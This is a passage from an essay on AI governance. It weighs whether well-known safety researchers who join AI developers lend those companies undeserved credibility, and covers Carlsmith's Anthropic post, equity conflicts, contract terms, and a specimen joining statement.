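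One participant in the dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board argued that anyone who works at OpenAI gives the whole company some legitimacy, including its most dangerous projects, so the job is worthwhile only if they do enough good to make up for that. The participant doubted that a typical hire would manage it, because it takes political skill and resistance to social pressure as well as research ability. The argument is much stronger for the few researchers whose names appear in headlines than for a typical hire, who adds very little legitimacy because lawmakers haven't heard of them.

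### Whether companies can buy goodwill more cheaply

A different reply is that hiring people to study extinction is a strange way for a company to improve its reputation. In an online discussion of technical safety jobs, one participant argued that extinction risk seems weird to anyone who doesn't already take it very seriously. A company that wants goodwill can get more of it for the same money from other work it calls safety. On this view, researchers who study more familiar harms, or how to share the benefits of AI, should worry more about lending the company credibility. If the company would get the same goodwill elsewhere whenever a researcher turned it down, q is close to zero.

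Others answered that people who worry about extinction have some influence and include good machine learning engineers, whom the companies want to hire. This seems right, because the value of goodwill depends on whose it is. A campaign about child safety may impress millions of parents but do nothing to sway a doctoral student choosing between two developers. A company can also gain goodwill fairly cheaply by hiring a researcher on a good salary and giving them no power. A comment on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that it is always cheaper to market yourself as having a virtue than to have it.

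Meta and xAI have employed few well-known safety researchers, so their experience is a partial test of whether companies need such people. If companies do need them, the lack should have hurt both Meta and xAI.

Meta does look weaker in recruitment, trailing Anthropic in both hiring and keeping staff in the SignalFire and Zeki Data figures. But OpenAI, which had employed many more famous safety researchers, kept only slightly more of its recruits than Meta did, and people leaving DeepMind chose Meta nearly as often as Anthropic. Meta can evidently attract excellent staff without a reputation for safety, though it may have to pay them more. If so, that reputation saves a company money, and the claim about cheaper goodwill is wrong for some recruits.

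Sales are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's guardrails may have helped it win business customers, but customers can test a guardrail without knowing who designed it. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its revenue is a poor measure of what AI buyers want. xAI is a better comparison because it sells its models, but its customers also care about price and performance.

Neither company seems to have suffered on regulation. Meta, like OpenAI and Google, opposed SB 1047 and got the veto it wanted. Meta and xAI later signed the White House accord on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI. At first sight, this supports the view that famous safety researchers make little difference to lawmakers.

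But most of these rules cover a whole industry. If respected researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made lawmakers less worried about AI companies in general, Meta and xAI would have enjoyed the lighter rules without hiring any themselves. A comparison between companies would then show no difference, however large q was. The environmental experiments also suggest that companies that stay out of a voluntary effort can sustain demand for a law. If Malhotra and colleagues' finding carries over to AI, Meta's and xAI's lack of famous safety researchers helps the case for regulation, and a researcher who joined either company could have an unusually high q.

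The claim about cheaper goodwill is therefore probably right about the general public and wrong about recruits who fear extinction. The comparison can't show whether it is right about legislators.

### When p and q are high

A researcher's p is higher when they hold decision rights, when executives have strong reasons to keep them, and when the company hasn't yet announced its plans. It also depends heavily on what they ask for. *Ten people on the inside* describes a scenario in which ten concerned employees work at a company that mostly doesn't share their worries. Startups often let staff work without much oversight, so the ten can put some safety measures in place, gather evidence of risk and do alignment research. But they have little political capital, so they have to be careful.

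Such a group might have a good chance of adding a cheap monitoring system and almost no chance of delaying a profitable launch. The monitoring system can still be worth the effort, since a 50% chance of removing 0.02 points of risk has the same expected value as a 5% chance of removing 0.2 points. But at a company like this, p tends to fall as B rises, so a researcher who takes p from the easy requests and B from the hard ones will badly overestimate pB.

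Most of the conditions that raise q lie outside the company. The researcher's name matters more when a decision is close, because one senator's change of mind won't defeat a bill with a thirty-vote majority. It also matters more when the people deciding already know and trust the researcher, when they have little other evidence, and when the job sounds more powerful than it is. A company can raise q by mentioning the researcher to officials in private, and the researcher may never find out. If the environmental results apply, q also rises as the last few developers make similar hires.

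A governor who is undecided about signing a bill might well be swayed by learning that a researcher who once advised them now works for one of the companies it covers. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the same governor would probably ask to see the logs before giving the researcher's new job any weight.

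## How a researcher can limit the use of their name

A governor or senator usually learns from the company or the news that a famous researcher has joined a developer. The researcher can at least publish their own account of what the job means. Joe Carlsmith did this on 3 November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic.

### Carlsmith's post

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In his post, he went through the main arguments against his decision to join Anthropic. The company might do more harm than good by speeding up the race to build powerful AI, and it might already employ too many of the field's safety researchers. The job might also limit what he could say in public, or gradually change what he believed. He had answers to most of these, but admitted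 that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company.

His last worry was that the move would "signal an inaccurate degree of endorsement" and lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. He accepted that it signalled something, since he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors. He then wrote that he was much more worried about misaligned AI than he thought a typical Anthropic leader or employee was, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also criticised the company's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements. He said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to object every time he disagreed with it.

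He put the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing this. He wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had worked on such a plan for much of a year, and the most promising one he could describe was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He thought a wiser world would not let any company try yet. He still considered the job worth trying, partly because developers are well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing evidence of danger. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do them if they would seriously hurt its business.

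He also published the terms he had agreed for his own writing. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there, such as his work on the document that describes how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans. He would consider being unable to write as much as he wanted a strong reason to leave. He told readers that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but he didn't say whether they had asked for changes.

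These terms are generous, but they require approval on the subject he now knows best. In March 2026 he spoke at Yale Law School about writing constitutions for AI systems and mentioned that he had helped write Claude's. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) records him telling the audience that he was speaking only for himself. A listener couldn't tell from that whether Anthropic had approved the talk or whether he had left out criticism that it might not have approved.

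### How readers took it

Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He thought the replies were much weaker than the objections, and that Carlsmith could have done more good by lobbying for an international treaty. Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong each argument was. Chappell seems right that there is no contradiction, because someone can think a company is dangerous and still expect to make it less dangerous by working there. Colbourn's point about the treaty is harder to answer. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about what else he could be doing, but he chose not to explain his thinking on this, so readers can't check it.

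A post that sounds like an argument against joining a company is at least hard to use in a recruitment advertisement. But frankness can also raise the company's standing, because a developer that hires someone who says the developer might end humanity appears to tolerate dissent. The OpenAI Foundation invited this conclusion when it praised Christiano's independence. Developers deserve some of this credit, since a company that punished its critics would deserve less trust. Still, tolerating a blog post is much easier than postponing a model, and even a careless developer could do it.

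Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. A researcher who gives a double-digit risk of extinction may therefore seem honest to some readers but appear to others to be promoting a product.

A disclaimer also reaches fewer people than news of the researcher's work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, credited Amanda Askell and Carlsmith with driving the writing of Claude's constitution and called it "an amazingly great document", though not sufficient on its own. The praise may be deserved, but someone who reads only the review learns that a thoughtful person helped write Anthropic's rules, not how dangerous that person thinks Anthropic is.

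Reporters are more likely to repeat a startling reservation than a polite one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) led with Christiano's fear of losing control of AI and mentioned his new post only as the occasion for his statement. A researcher who wants reporters to repeat a reservation should make it specific and put it near the top of their statement. They can also send it directly to the officials working on an AI bill, since mistaken trust among a few legislators could do more harm than among thousands of casual readers.

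### Terms to agree before signing

A disclaimer is only a request to outsiders to be careful about what they infer, so a prominent researcher could ask for a contract clause that forbids the company to use their name in advertising, recruitment, fundraising or lobbying without written consent. This would make it harder for the company to tell a senator, for example, that a bill is unnecessary because the researcher works there. The clause would need exceptions for staff lists and legal filings.

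The clause would barely inconvenience a careful company, apart from some delay when it had a good reason to mention the researcher. It wouldn't bind journalists, and a lobbyist could still bring up the name in a private meeting. The contract could require the company to record each use and show the researcher the record, but a lobbyist who broke the rule would probably leave that conversation out. No well-known safety researcher appears to have published such a clause. Carlsmith has published terms on what he may write about Anthropic, but they don't cover what Anthropic may say about him.

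The researcher should also get a written promise that the company will never ask them to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It is best to get this before joining, because a departing employee may have shares at stake. The promise should also cover similar restrictions under other names. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the LessWrong copy of Christiano's statement, quoted a summary of OpenAI's old exit agreement. According to the summary, the agreement also barred people from interfering with the company's relationships with investors, suppliers and prospective employees. A former researcher bound by such a term might hesitate to advise a student against taking a job there. Anthropic has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, so the request is realistic, though ordinary confidentiality would still apply.

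Publishing decision rights addresses a different mistake, which is assuming that a famous researcher can stop a release. OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing them, through its agreement with California's attorney general about the Safety and Security Committee. The agreement was already public when Christiano made his statement, but the statement described the committee's role only in general terms. One commenter on the statement had never heard that the committee could delay a release, and said that confirmation would greatly improve their opinion of OpenAI's governance. Another commenter had to supply the agreement's wording. When announcing the job, a researcher should say exactly what power they have, even if they have none.

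When a researcher obtains strong powers, the company can no longer be vague about who makes decisions, and outsiders can blame the researcher for failing to stop a bad release. Outsiders may also trust the company more, but the company has at least partly earned that extra trust.

### Shares and the ability to leave

Most developers pay safety staff partly in shares, which could lose value if the staff recommend delaying a model. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a LessWrong post, calls this an extreme conflict of interest and proposes paying cash to the people responsible for raising the alarm. If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and a delay would cut their value by 5%, raising the alarm would cost the evaluator $100,000. Advising the company to drop out of the race could cost most of the $2 million.

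One reply was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. Their colleagues might then respect a warning more, because they would see that the evaluators stood to lose by giving it. Someone answered that a well-run company would act on the evidence regardless of how much the evaluator had lost. The objector agreed but didn't expect companies to be run that way, and still favoured cash on balance.

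The change looks affordable. Another commenter estimated that large developers paid mid-level staff $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At those rates, replacing equity with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but only about $17 million for 30 risk evaluators. The company would first have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator, which it ought to do anyway.

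In the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's post, someone asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his judgement might affect whether Anthropic trains or releases a model. Before he answered, another Anthropic employee argued that shares made very little difference to their own decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Friends, colleagues and the status of the job seemed to them much larger sources of bias. They guessed that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views ten times as much as shares did.

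A third person pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this as a reasonable doubt for an outsider, but remained confident. Someone else observed that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, so even honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient answer. This seems to be the strongest argument for cash, because a small bias could decide the matter when the test results support either choice.

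A company can easily stop paying someone in shares, and outsiders can verify a contract that pays only cash. The employee may well be right that friends matter more than shares, but nobody can easily replace all their friends, and outsiders have no way to measure how much influence friends at work have.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, and that refusing equity would largely remove it. He decided to accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough to receive them, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He mentioned the money he could give away, but also his security, his freedom to fund future projects, and the possibility of having children. He worried that if safety staff alone gave up equity without more cash in return, good researchers who cared about pay would choose other jobs.

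Charities might lose a lot as well. According to one commenter, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million in shares could donate $2 million and bring in another $6 million. A later employee with the same shares could get a match on at most $1 million, which would bring in another $1 million. A donor may have good reasons to keep the shares, but pledging them doesn't remove the conflict, since the charities also receive less if the company does badly.

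These reasons probably aren't enough for someone who joins mainly to be a trusted judge of risk. One participant cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the other employee refusing it, because Carlsmith's independence might one day matter more to outsiders. Christiano has no OpenAI shares, so at least one prominent researcher has taken a senior role without them.

A researcher who gives up equity still has a salary to lose, and one who needs next month's pay may stay quiet or stay too long. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could leave comfortably, and to be comfortable if his shares lost value. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check it, and it is much harder for a new graduate with debts than for someone who has been well paid for years.

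### Speaking while still employed

If a researcher says nothing for two years after publishing a disclaimer, outsiders may assume that the researcher is no longer worried. Two Anthropic employees avoided this when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

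Their posts made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. But both men were responding to someone else's resignation, and neither was mainly objecting to a particular decision at Anthropic. If nobody had resigned and they had stayed silent, outsiders wouldn't have known whether they approved.

It would help if a researcher promised to publish a short statement every six months about whether they would take the job again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of researchers at careful companies and 50% at careless ones would say yes. An outsider who is 50% confident that a company is careful should move to 64% after a yes, and to 17% if the researcher says no or publishes nothing. A yes would therefore be stronger evidence than the researcher's decision to stay was in the earlier example. Money and loyalty would also affect the statements, so the real gain might be smaller. The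 researcher would lose some goodwill each time they criticised the company, and colleagues might become more careful about what they shared. No prominent researcher seems to have made such a promise.

Supporting a law is a more direct way for researchers to stop a company from using their names against that law. A senator can hardly treat a researcher's job as a reason to reject a bill that the researcher has publicly asked the senator to pass. The easiest way to show support is to sign a joint statement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted about 1,337 signatures from employees on the 2026 statement asking the US government to help control the pace of AI progress. Signing alongside so many others carries little risk, but a legislator learns little from it about what any one signer thinks of a particular bill.

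Carlsmith's experience shows how hard it can be to agree on the wording of a joint statement. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. When a commenter asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he answered that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but hadn't decided what sort of public support it should require, and that he might still sign. His hesitation is reasonable, but legislators who look for his name on the statement won't see the reason it's missing. A letter in his own words about one bill, sent before the vote, would avoid this problem, though it might put him in open conflict with Anthropic's lobbyists.

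### Evaluating from outside

A researcher can also refuse the job and test the company's models from outside, as staff at METR and Redwood Research have done. They have no shares in the company and no manager there, and can criticise it without resigning. However, they have less access than employees, which was a problem for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

Outside evaluators can also lend credibility, as those investigators did when OpenAI cited their work to Representative Casar. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators like their work because it seems cooperative and purely factual, but that people will regret having listened to them if the findings make them complacent about AI. Outside evaluators therefore need some of the same protections as employees, especially the right to publish what the company did not let them test. A company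 that insists on approving the report gets the credibility of an outside evaluator's name without an independent check.

### A specimen joining statement

The following statement combines several of these measures. Halden is an imaginary developer, and the researcher is well known enough to bargain with it.

> On 1 March I will become head of safety testing at Halden. I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and no developer, including Halden, has an adequate plan to prevent it. Halden released its last model before outside testers had finished, and I think that was a mistake. I can delay a release by up to 60 days. The chief executive can overrule me, but must announce that decision within a week. My taking this job is not a reason to vote against a law. Halden will not use my name in advertising, recruitment, fundraising or lobbying without my written consent,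 and I will publish any consent I give. Halden will pay me in cash, and I own none of its shares. I could live for two years without a salary. I have signed nothing that stops me from criticising Halden, now or after I leave, though I must protect its technical secrets. I support the bill in the state senate that would make Halden pay for outside audits. Every January and July I will say in public whether I would take this job again. Halden's lawyers read this statement before I published it and asked for one change, which I refused.

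The researcher first states her exact job, because a headline saying she has "joined" Halden could describe almost any role. She then gives her estimate of the risk, where a reporter is likely to quote it. Criticising the early release is more useful than saying she disagrees with Halden about some things, because readers can look up what happened and see whether Halden does it again.

She states how long the delay lasts so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent veto. The chief executive must announce an override, so outsiders can find out when she has been overruled without her having to leak anything or resign.

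A sentence from the researcher about voting is narrower than a general disclaimer of endorsement, and a senator can quote it in reply to a lobbyist. The limits she sets on the use of her name support that sentence. She also publishes each consent she gives, so outsiders can see when she has helped Halden promote itself. She might reasonably consent to a recruitment notice for her own team.

Being paid in cash removes her direct stake in Halden's share price, and her savings make it easier to give up the salary. Readers have to take her word for the savings. She mentions technical secrets because a promise of complete openness would be false and readers should know she may have evidence she can't share. She tells legislators more by naming a bill that would cost Halden money than she would by supporting regulation in general.

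Because her statements are due in January and July, people can notice if one is missing. Readers can tell from the remark about the lawyers that Halden saw the text but didn't control it. If she had agreed to remove a sentence, she should have said so, even if she couldn't reveal what it was.
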